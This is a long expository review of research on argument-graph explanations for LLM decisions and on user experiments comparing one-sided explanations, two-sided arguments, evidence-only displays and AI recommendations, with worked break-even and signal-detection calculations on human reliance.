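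These corrections apply to one case at a time, so if the same bad argument appears for the next claim, the user has to find it again. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) calls this "local" contestability and aims for a global version, using graphs built from policy documents that apply to many cases.

In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose using argument graphs for the kind of evidence display that Miller had suggested for diagnosing skin lesions. In their illustration, symptoms support or attack possible diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. Antivirals and antibiotics each score 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. They argue that this is better than calculating the weight of evidence statistically, partly because one hypothesis can count for or against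 another and users can contest any part of the graph. They haven't tested the approach with users. Their ranking is closer to a verdict than Miller's unranked shortlist, although they describe it as the system's preferences rather than a decision.

### Where do the base scores come from?

In most of these systems, the base scores come from asking a language model to rate each argument. The verdict follows exactly from the graph, but the graph doesn't explain why the model rated one argument at 0.9 and another at 0.6.

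It isn't clear what it would mean for these scores to be calibrated. If a model gives many claims a 70% chance of being true, one can check whether about 70% of them are. An argument has no comparable outcome, since it can be factually correct and still irrelevant. Freedman and colleagues prompted the model for a single number covering both whether the argument is true and how well it supports or refutes the claim. When Han and colleagues scored these separately, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 78.4%. Comparing the scores with human ratings might not settle the matter, because people would probably disagree about how strong an argument is.

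Researchers therefore mostly judge the scores by whether they lead to correct verdicts. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared asking the model for a score with three methods that generate ten samples and measure how much they vary. Asking for a score was the most accurate method in 25 of the 36 combinations of dataset, model and type of graph they tried, and it was never significantly worse than the best. It also had the best Brier score for the claim in 18. The models were fairly small, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

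This suggests that asking is better than the alternatives, but not that the scores are calibrated. The Brier score evaluates the claim's final strength, which combines several base scores, so it can't show whether an argument rated 0.8 deserved that rating.

Scores that produce the right verdict can also be poor measures of argument quality, which is a problem when users are supposed to inspect the scores and object to the ones that look wrong. In the 2026 study, Freedman and colleagues tested scores on sets of four arguments that GPT-5 had written in descending order of quality. Scores from prompting matched the intended order well, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The trained scorer with the best accuracy on the 750 claims had a correlation of only 0.71. When the researchers also trained it to rank arguments correctly and to score paraphrases consistently, the correlation rose to 0.92,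 but accuracy on those claims fell from 67.7% to 58.4% (on AVeriTeC it hardly changed).

The wording of an argument also affects its score. Prompted scores for paraphrases of the same argument had a standard deviation of about 0.11 (a variance of 0.013). In the worked example above, lowering the supporter's score from 0.8 to 0.7 would have lowered the claim's score from 0.54 to 0.49 and reversed the verdict, so rewording the argument could plausibly have reversed it too. Training roughly halved the variance. Yin and colleagues list stability under small changes as a requirement for rules that rank hypotheses, and say it is unclear whether existing rules meet it.

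### Tests with people

Very few studies have tested these systems with users. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations in 2024, but in their follow-up two years later, they still left to future work whether the explanations help people make decisions. The paper on ArgLLM-App reports no user study either.

The closest experiment, *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), compared argument maps with ordinary text. The researchers had GPT-5.4 turn its reasoning for an answer into a map of premises, conclusions, supports and objections, then derived both a graph and a text from that map so that they had the same content. The 204 participants answered easy and hard questions that required either verbal or visual reasoning. The map explained an answer the AI had already given and had no scores for users to adjust, so the experiment did not test an ArgLLM.

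On verbal questions, the graphs helped people match their trust to whether the AI was right, especially on harder questions and among more analytical thinkers. But people found the graphs more mentally demanding and less satisfying than text. On visual questions, people found the graphs more engaging and helpful than text, but their trust depended less on whether the AI was right.

Some of the effort comes from reading. When ten people tried an early version with full sentences in the boxes, one said, "I still had to read a lot of text." The researchers then cut the text in the boxes to a few keywords and showed the full sentence when the user hovered over them.

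## Are people more accurate with both sides than with one explanation?

Hardly anyone has tested argument graphs with users, but a few experiments have tested a simpler display, two opposing texts. Showing both sides helped people reject wrong AI answers, but in two of the three closest experiments it also made them reject more right ones. Whether it makes people more accurate therefore depends on how often the AI is right. In the best-known experiment, people would have been more accurate with both sides than with a single explanation only if the AI had been right less than 60% of the time.

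### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

Si and colleagues wanted claims that were hard to check, so they took 200, half of them true, from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims written from Wikipedia to fool other people. Checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

The researchers recruited 80 crowdworkers and put 16 in each of five groups. Each person judged 20 claims, so each group made 320 judgments. The fourth group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, and the fifth saw the Wikipedia passages together with the one-sided explanation. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

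| | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Showing people both sides instead of a one-sided explanation raised their accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. Both differences were statistically significant. Weighting the two cases by how often ChatGPT was right gives an overall accuracy of about 69% with both sides, compared with the 74% that Si and colleagues report for the one-sided explanation. Always accepting ChatGPT's answer would have been more accurate than either, at 78%.

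The two-sided display added a second argument and also removed the verdict. People with a one-sided explanation could adopt ChatGPT's answer, while people with both sides had to decide which text to believe. The experiment can't show how much of the change came from each difference.

Participants spent 1.01 minutes per claim with the one-sided explanation, 2.53 with the passages, and 2.7 with the passages and explanation. In the group that saw both sides, people who took longer were no more accurate than people who were quick (correlation −0.008).

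Participants also explained their decisions in their own words. When shown both sides, they most often compared how convincing the two texts were (41.8%). One participant complained that a supporting text "seems like it's trying too hard to make the claim true". In another 26.9% of cases, they noticed that both texts pointed to the same answer and chose it. For example, one false claim mentioned "the only verified original sled prop from *Citizen Kane*", but the text meant to support it acknowledged that there had been more than one sled.

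So in more than a quarter of cases, ChatGPT gave people a strong hint by failing to argue one side. The hint is useful, but it depends on the model being bad at the task.

When ChatGPT did argue for a false claim, it sometimes made up the evidence. One claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. According to Wikipedia, he ranked fifth. ChatGPT gave the correct rank in its refutation, but some participants believed its supporting text, which ranked him third "according to the evidence from Wikipedia".

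In the Neptune example, a careful reader could see that the refutation made no sense. The two texts about Torre both make sense, but they cite the same source for different numbers. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell which is right without looking it up, and the display didn't include the passage.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of such mistakes. Even when they were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who read ChatGPT's texts, whether one-sided or two-sided, were less confident than people who read the passages, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

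### The break-even accuracy

The break-even accuracy is the AI accuracy at which the two displays leave people equally accurate. Let p be the share of questions the AI gets right. Using the figures from Si and colleagues, people's expected accuracy is:

- 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) with a one-sided explanation
- 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p) with both sides

People are more accurate with both sides than with one explanation if their gain on the AI's errors, 0.21(1 − p), is larger than their loss on its correct answers, 0.14p, where p is the share of the AI's answers that are correct. This is true if p is less than 0.21/0.35, or 60%.

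This threshold is very imprecise because each group had only 16 people. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations, treating the gain and the loss as independent, gives a 95% range of about 25% to 85%. An AI that is right 95% of the time is still above that range.

However, accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and often they aren't. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs C times as much as rejecting a right one. Both sides are then better if 0.21C(1 − p) is greater than 0.14p, which means that C has to be greater than (2/3) × p/(1 − p):

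| AI accuracy | People's accuracy, one-sided | People's accuracy, both sides | How many times as costly a missed error must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 66% | 66% | 1 |
| 78% | 76% | 69% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 82% | 71% | 6 |
| 95% | 84% | 72% | 12.7 |
| 99% | 86% | 73% | 66 |

A ratio of 12.7 is not unusual. If someone asks an AI whether two medicines are safe to take together, believing a wrong "yes" could put them in hospital, while doubting a correct "yes" might only lead to an unnecessary call to a pharmacist. But believing a wrong "no" also leads only to a call. The harm from a mistake depends on what the AI said as well as on whether it was right, so it might make sense to show both sides only when the AI says "yes".

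The formula also leaves out the time it takes to read a second argument. That time hardly matters for a serious medical question, but it could matter a lot to someone checking hundreds of minor claims.

### Would the figures stay the same with a better AI?

The calculation assumes that people's accuracy within each group of questions stays fixed while the AI improves. This probably isn't true, and it's hard to say which way the threshold would move.

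One reason is that better models tend to make fewer obvious mistakes. In 40.7% of the cases where participants rejected a wrong one-sided explanation, they did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes was false, then listed facts that showed it was true. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent. If a newer model contradicts itself less often, people will probably catch fewer of its errors from a one-sided explanation and the 35% will fall, which would make the second argument more valuable.

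But a better model would also be better at arguing for the wrong side. It would rarely write a supposed refutation that agreed with the claim, so readers would lose the hint that they used in 26.9% of cases. Their accuracy when shown both sides could then fall, including on questions where the AI is right. The remaining errors would mostly be on hard questions, where the evidence for the wrong answer already looks good.

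People who know that an AI is right 95% of the time may also, with good reason, accept its answers more readily than Si and colleagues' participants did. With a one-sided explanation, this would raise their accuracy above 87% when the AI is right and lower it below 35% when the AI is wrong.

One-sided explanations can also do much better than they did in this experiment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a test with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer were right on 62.5% of the questions it got right and 27.5% of those it got wrong. An explanation written by a language model raised these figures to 89.2% and 47.5%. If a two-sided display scored 73% and 56% on the same task, the break-even accuracy would be about 34%. Nobody has tested a two-sided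 display on these questions, so this only shows how sensitive the break-even accuracy is to how well the one-sided explanation works.

### Letting people question the model

Participants in the fact-checking experiment could only read what ChatGPT had written. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people and let them question the model as well. Each person answered four questions, one each about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The researchers chose subjects that most people know little about, and selected the questions so that GPT-3.5 had been right on exactly three of the four. (One passage in the paper names GPT-4 instead, but the method section, the appendix and the later published version all give GPT-3.5.)

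Participants first answered each question on their own and estimated their chance of being right. Half of them then read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer. Everyone then talked freely with the model before giving a final answer. The instructions suggested ways to test the model, such as asking about each answer separately in a new conversation. A button also let participants put the original question straight to the model, so both groups could easily get its answer. Participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question.

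Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% of the time afterwards, significantly below the 75% that GPT-3.5 achieved alone. As in the fact-checking experiment, they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who hadn't were right 69% of the time. Only the second group was significantly less accurate than the model, which was right 75% of the time. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups, so the results don't establish that the arguments helped. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 10.

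The arguments also made people's probabilities less accurate. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. Recchia and colleagues probably added up the errors for both answers, which doubles the score. On the single-answer scale, even someone who was completely certain of every answer and right 73% of the time would score only 0.27. If the scores are doubled, always answering 50% would score 0.5 instead of the usual 0.25, and both groups did better than that.

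Recchia and colleagues attribute the difference to how much people deferred to the model. Those who hadn't read the arguments were more confident in its answers, which usually improved their scores because the model was usually right. A display that makes people less confident will therefore worsen their Brier score on every question where they would otherwise have been confident and right.

The most encouraging result is that participants who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong than participants who hadn't (p < 0.001). The two groups together were right in 72 of 192 such cases, or 37.5%. With about 96 cases in each group, a difference that significant would normally require a gap of more than 20 percentage points, such as 49% against 26%. The researchers did not find a corresponding loss on the questions the model got right. There may still have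 been a small one, since a 23-point gap on a quarter of the questions would alone have raised overall accuracy by almost 6 points, and the actual difference was 4.

This result deserves some caution, partly because the analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to it in advance. Also, in 20 of the 72 cases where people seemed to catch an error, GPT-3.5 had been wrong when the researchers first asked it but supported the right answer in the conversation, so there was no longer an error to catch. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from what it told them, or both.

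*Confirmation Bias* (2026), the version published a year later, calls this experiment preliminary. It also says that its results apply only to the simple methods tested and provide little evidence about whether people can supervise more capable AI systems in other ways.

The two experiments appear to disagree about the break-even accuracy. It is 60% by Si and colleagues' figures, but in the later experiment people with both arguments were still slightly ahead at 75%. The difference could easily be due to chance. It could also be because Recchia and colleagues' participants talked with the model, which may have let them recover from a misleading argument. They also knew that the model was right most of the time, and they could still ask for its verdict.

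### Tests with newer models

Both experiments used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, and nobody seems to have repeated either one with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer test is in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and a related model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations.

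The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the explanations to some extent but usually couldn't solve the problems. There were five groups of 25 people. Each person saw eight problems, four of which the AI had answered correctly, and judged whether each answer was right. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Unlike in the fact-checking experiment, everyone saw the AI's answer, including the people who got both sides.

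| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

The pattern is similar to the one Si and colleagues found, but the effects are smaller. Showing both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 11 points and of right answers by about 6, which gives a break-even AI accuracy of about 64%. At an AI accuracy of 95%, a missed error would have to do about 11 times as much harm as a rejected correct answer for showing both sides to break even. The break-even accuracy is close to the earlier 60% partly by luck, because each acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 10 points.

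People in this study were slightly more accurate overall with both sides than with a one-sided explanation, but the researchers had deliberately set the AI's accuracy at 50%, because people who trust a nearly perfect AI will score well whatever explanation they get. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the study, their accuracy would have been about 71% with a one-sided explanation and 66% with both sides.

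The benefit of seeing both sides seemed to depend on what people already knew. Among participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 56.7% with both sides and 51.2% with the one-sided explanation. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 61.5% with both sides and 76.9% with the one-sided explanation. The second comparison probably includes very few answers, since the researchers had chosen problems that were too hard for the participants.

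Newer models can argue against a correct answer without making anything up. In an example from the paper, the AI had evaluated an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as getting the sign of one term wrong, and which of the other options would result. It included no claim that the AI had made any of these mistakes. A reader might notice this and conclude that the objection is empty, or miss it and become suspicious of a correct answer for no reason.

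Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, ran a larger fact-checking experiment in which 208 people had access to the source documents, but it did not include a two-sided display. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the study, reports that explanations did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation. If this holds more generally, a second argument may have less overreliance to correct when people can easily check the evidence themselves.

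### Are people more discerning or just more doubtful?

If seeing both sides makes people accept fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones, they may be no better at telling the two apart. Signal detection theory separates discernment from caution by measuring discernment as d′ = z(R) − z(W), where R is the share of right answers that people accept, W is the share of wrong answers they accept, and z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. If people accept right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is 0. If they only become more cautious, R and W both fall but d′ stays the same.

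Applying this to the published averages gives:

| | Si and colleagues | Palod and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided explanation | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Both sides | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.91 | – |
| Full reasoning | – | 0.57 |

By this measure, people who saw both sides in the fact-checking experiment were almost exactly as discerning as people who saw one, but less willing to believe ChatGPT. In the newer experiment, people who saw both sides were slightly more discerning. Palod and colleagues say that only showing both sides improved people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but people who read the AI's full reasoning did at least as well.

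These are rough calculations from group averages, and the samples are too small to rule out a real improvement. The results from Recchia and colleagues are also mixed. On average, talking to GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds people gave its original answer by about 5 if they hadn't read the two arguments and by about 3 if they had. The researchers found no significant evidence that this difference depended on whether the model was right, which suggests that the arguments made people doubt the model in general. But the greater accuracy on questions the model got wrong, without a clear loss on the others, suggests that the arguments also helped people somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones.

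If the second argument does little more than make people doubtful, a short warning that the AI is often wrong might work about as well, without the extra reading or the risk of an invented fact like Joe Torre's ranking. None of these experiments compared a second argument with such a warning.

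## Does it help to withhold the AI's verdict and show only the evidence?

In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw both sides got a second argument but not ChatGPT's verdict, so we can't tell from the results which change mattered. In his proposal for evaluative AI, Miller argues that the verdict causes much of the harm and that a decision aid should usually leave it out. Later experiments suggest that people copy fewer of an AI's mistakes when they can't see its answer. But only one found that people made better decisions this way than with recommendations, and in that experiment the AI was wrong half the time.

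### Miller's case against recommendations

Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends who both have good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Most AI decision aids are like Bluster. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never gives you an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, all but three chose Prudence.

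He has two main objections to recommendations. The first is that people who have seen a recommended answer tend to accept or dismiss it without giving much thought to the other options. The second is that a recommendation gives people another problem to solve. A doctor who wants to know whether a lesion is a melanoma must also work out whether the AI's reasoning is sound, and the AI's explanation helps mostly with the second question. If the doctor finds the explanation unconvincing, the tool offers little help in assessing the alternatives.

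Evaluative AI starts from the user's own hypotheses because, according to the research Miller draws on, experts use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few, then look for evidence about each. In one study he cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool for such people should let them pick the diagnosis they suspect and see the evidence for and against it, as Miller's skin-lesion prototype does.

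Other researchers had already tried withholding the AI's answer for 30 seconds, or until the user had made a first guess. Miller thinks this only delays the recommendation, because the explanation still covers only the AI's preferred answer. He suggests, among other things, a tool that lets the user choose first and then prompts them to consider other options if its assessment differs enough from theirs. That prompt would reveal part of the AI's verdict when the user most needs it.

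Miller recommends his approach only for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes effort most people would rather avoid. Withholding the verdict also deprives the user of strong evidence when the AI is accurate.

### Weight of evidence

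To show evidence for and against an option, a program has to decide which facts count on which side, and by how much. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, it is

log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The weight is positive if the evidence is more common when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less common. Suppose the hypothesis is that a house belongs in the top price bracket. Here are two features with invented percentages, using natural logarithms:

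- The house has a fireplace, like 60% of top-bracket houses and 20% of the others. The weight is ln(0.6/0.2) = +1.10.
- The house is over 80 years old, like 10% of top-bracket houses and 30% of the others. The weight is ln(0.1/0.3) = −1.10.

By Bayes' rule, the weight is how much the evidence should change the log-odds of the hypothesis. If the house starts with a 50% chance of being in the top bracket, the fireplace raises that to 75% and the age lowers it back to 50%.

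The total weight is 0, the same as for a house nobody knows anything about. A user who saw only "50%" couldn't tell the two cases apart, but seeing both weights makes it clear that the evidence conflicts. The user may also know something that resolves the conflict, such as that the owners have just renovated the house. Users can also discount evidence they think is irrelevant. Le and colleagues give the example of a clinician who ignores dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion, even though the model gives it a large weight. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a web tool that shows this kind of evidence for skin cancer images.

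Adding up the weights is exact only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. If two features reflect the same thing, such as kitchen quality and construction quality, adding their weights partly double-counts the evidence. With more than two options, "not in the top bracket" mixes cheap houses with mid-priced ones, so features that are independent within each bracket usually aren't independent within the mixture.

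Readers can also work out the verdict from the weights. If all the options started out equally likely, the program's prediction is the one with the highest total weight.

### House prices: fewer copied mistakes

Le and colleagues tested this kind of display with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 American houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw each house's construction quality, age, location, fireplaces, kitchen quality and air conditioning. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw the same weights without the prediction, so they weren't told which price the evidence was about. A third group didn't see the prediction either, but could look at the weights for each of the three prices.

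| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all three prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

People who saw the evidence for all three prices had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups. They took no longer, and they followed the AI's wrong predictions much less often than people who saw its recommendations, though they also followed its right ones somewhat less often.

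The second group lets us separate the two changes that the fact-checking experiment combined. Hiding the prediction lowered overreliance by 20 points but raised underreliance by 23. Adding the evidence for the other prices then lowered underreliance by 17 points and barely changed overreliance. So hiding the verdict seems to have made people less likely to copy the AI's mistakes, and the extra evidence seems to have helped them find the right answer. However, the second group had an unusually confusing display, and many people in it ignored the evidence and went by the features of the house.

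People who saw evidence for all three prices also seem to have become more discerning, not just more doubtful. The discernment measure from the previous section, calculated from the group averages, is 0.61 for them and 0.28 for people who saw recommendations. In the fact-checking experiment, it hardly differed between people who saw one side and people who saw both.

Showing only the evidence may have helped partly because it showed people how uncertain the AI was. For one house, the evidence for "low" and "medium" was about equally strong, and participants noticed this. The group with recommendations saw only the predicted price and the reasons for it, not the probability the AI assigned to it. Adding that probability might have provided some of the same benefit, but the experiment didn't test this.

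Hiding the verdict did not protect participants when the evidence itself was misleading. For another house, all the evidence about "medium" supported it, and there was strong evidence against "high". In a smaller follow-up study, every participant who saw this evidence chose "medium", but the house had sold for a high price.

The scores were also poor in absolute terms. If the Brier score uses the likelihood people gave to the price they chose, as the published formula suggests, someone who gave each price a one-third chance would score about 0.22, better than all three groups. The poor scores are less damning because Le and colleagues deliberately picked houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and confidently wrong on a quarter.

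That choice also favours any display that makes people rely on the AI less. Showing evidence for all three prices instead of a recommendation lowered overreliance by 21 points and raised underreliance by 7. If every extra rejection of a wrong prediction had led people to the right price, the two displays would produce equally accurate decisions at an AI accuracy of about 76%. If only half had, which is possible because there were two other prices to choose from, that accuracy would be about 61%.

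### Incomes: no gain

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from showing only the evidence. In the study, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and part-time work. The AI was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the characteristics into a probability. Participants saw bar charts and a written description of how much each characteristic raised or lowered the AI's estimate, as calculated by a method called SHAP.

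In one of the five groups, "evaluative AI", people had to press one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

| | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's probability only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| AI's probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

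Brier scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.154). The AI alone had a Brier score of 0.178. All three groups that could see evidence were significantly slower than the group with no help and the group that saw only the probability.

The study may have been too small to find a significant difference, especially since each person made only four estimates, but its results lean against evaluative AI. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, people using evaluative AI scored 0.029 worse than people who saw both the probability and the evidence, with a 95% range from 0.009 better to 0.067 worse. That range excludes the 0.023 improvement over recommendations that Le and colleagues found, although their Brier score works a little differently. The gap between evaluative AI and the probability alone is about three standard errors, but these were the best and worst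 of five groups, and picking them out after seeing the results exaggerates the gap.

People didn't use the evidence the way Miller had in mind. Of the 91 people who could request it, 57 opened both sides for all four individuals, usually within a few seconds of each other. They seem to have been opening everything available more than testing a hunch. When describing how they had decided, the group mentioned 1.6 characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 for people who had no AI. The other groups with an AI also mentioned fewer than 3.1. Kornowicz thinks people may have relied on the AI for some of the thinking even when it gave no recommendation.

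### Why did the two results differ?

Kornowicz lists several differences between the experiments:

- **Task.** Le and colleagues asked for one of three price brackets. The income question had only two possible answers, so the evidence for one was the evidence against the other, and there were no further hypotheses to explore.
- **Number of features.** Six characteristics of a house are much easier to weigh up than 20 characteristics of a person.
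- **Default visibility.** The house-price display opened with the evidence for a low price already visible, which Kornowicz suspects could have influenced people's judgments. In his evaluative AI group, people saw no evidence until they asked for it.
- **Incentives.** Kornowicz paid up to £6 for four accurate estimates, or £1.50 each. Le and colleagues paid a bonus of £2 to people who got at least 9 of the 12 houses right.

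The difference in pay probably doesn't explain much, because higher pay should have made people use the evidence more carefully, yet the study that paid more found no benefit. Showing the evidence by default could matter, since people who saw it immediately scored better (0.185) than people who had to request it (0.230). But failing to look can't be the whole explanation, because people who had to request the evidence also scored worse than people with no help at all (0.200). Some of that gap is probably chance.

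Two further differences seem at least as important. The first is how often the AI was wrong. Kornowicz's AI was right about 15 of the 20 individuals he drew on (75%), close to the highest break-even estimate above. At that accuracy, a display with the same effects as the one in the house-price study would produce little or no gain.

The other is how the recommendation was presented. Participants in Kornowicz's income study saw a probability, so they could already tell from a recommendation of 55% that the AI was unsure. In the house-price study, people could learn this only from the evidence. If showing the evidence for all three prices helped mainly by revealing the AI's uncertainty, evidence had much less to add in the income study. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time. By 2026, Yin and colleagues still counted only a handful of attempts to build evaluative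 AI.

### Hiding the answer of a chatbot, and advising doctors

Two other experiments hid the verdict without giving a case for each side. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be right or wrong, and answered again. For one group, the advice argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation. Another group saw ordinary advice followed by a reminder to verify it. The researchers counted only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice.

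| LSAT questions | Overreliance | Underreliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% |
| Answer hidden | 37% | 42% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |

Hiding the answer significantly reduced overreliance, while the increase in underreliance could be due to chance. In the jar task, where people had to finish the calculation themselves, both effects were large. When any move towards the advice counted as reliance, overreliance fell from 85% to 57% and underreliance rose from 9% to 33%. People also took longer, and their final answers were no more accurate on either task.

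The reminder is interesting because it is so easy to add. On the LSAT questions, the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice was 1.17 with ordinary advice, 1.54 with the answer hidden and 1.62 with the reminder. Only the reminder's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and with this many comparisons that is weak evidence. The reminder didn't significantly improve the ratio for the jars. As Bo and colleagues acknowledge, people would probably start to ignore the reminder if they saw it every day.

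Most of these participants were laypeople, whereas Miller had experts in mind. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers, who had limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a life-saving intervention. The providers made more correct decisions when the AI gave them a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than when they had no AI. The summary alone didn't significantly improve their decisions. But their decisions with the summary alone and with both didn't differ significantly, so it isn't clear that adding the recommendation helped.

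Unlike the audience at Miller's talk, the providers preferred the version with recommendations, although some thought the recommendations lacked nuance or could bias them. Miller also accepts that recommendations can be useful in an emergency, because there is little time to explore the options.

### Do recommendations bias people?

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, argue that recommendations lead people to accept weaker evidence, an important effect that may not show up in accuracy. In their experiment, 290 people saw sets of 16 words, including some red herrings, and had to say whether a given theme was present. They completed 10 practice trials with feedback and 10 test trials without it. The researchers used prepared answers from GPT-4, chosen so that 70% were correct.

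One group had no AI, and a second saw only the AI's recommendation. A third saw the recommendation with an explanation, and a fourth saw it with a way to explore alternative interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. But people without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only the recommendation.

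Benk and Miller used two measures to look for changes in how people decided. The first, which they call sensitivity, is the discernment measure from the previous section. The second, the criterion, measures caution. If H is the share of real themes a person accepts and F is the share of false themes they accept, sensitivity is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and the criterion is c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)].

The criterion measures how much evidence a person needs before saying yes. It is 0 for someone who is as likely to miss a real theme as to accept a false one, positive for someone reluctant to say yes, and negative for someone quick to say yes.

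For example, a person who accepts 60% of real themes and 20% of false ones has a d′ of 1.10 and a criterion of 0.29.

Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with people who had no AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation, 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation, and 0.21 lower for those who had a way to explore alternatives. It was 0.09 lower for people who saw only the evidence, which was not a significant difference. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a "hidden bias", while showing only the evidence leaves people's criterion roughly unchanged.

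The gap of 0.10 between the evidence-only group and the plain recommendation group is probably within the range of chance, since the standard error of each difference was 0.06. The gap of 0.25 between the evidence-only group and people who also got an explanation is much more convincing.

"Bias" is also a questionable word for the change. The baseline criterion in their statistical model was 1.16. If this is the criterion of the people who had no AI, they were very reluctant to say yes, and recommendations moved them towards the neutral value of 0. The following calculation assumes a d′ of 1 in every group and that half the themes were real:

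| | Criterion | Real themes accepted | False themes accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 1.16 | 25% | 5% | 60% |
| Evidence only | 1.07 | 28% | 6% | 61% |
| Recommendation | 0.97 | 32% | 7% | 62% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.82 | 37% | 9% | 64% |
| Neutral | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |

On these assumptions, the lower threshold improves accuracy slightly, but too little for a study of this size to detect reliably. People who saw recommendations would accept more false themes but miss fewer real ones.

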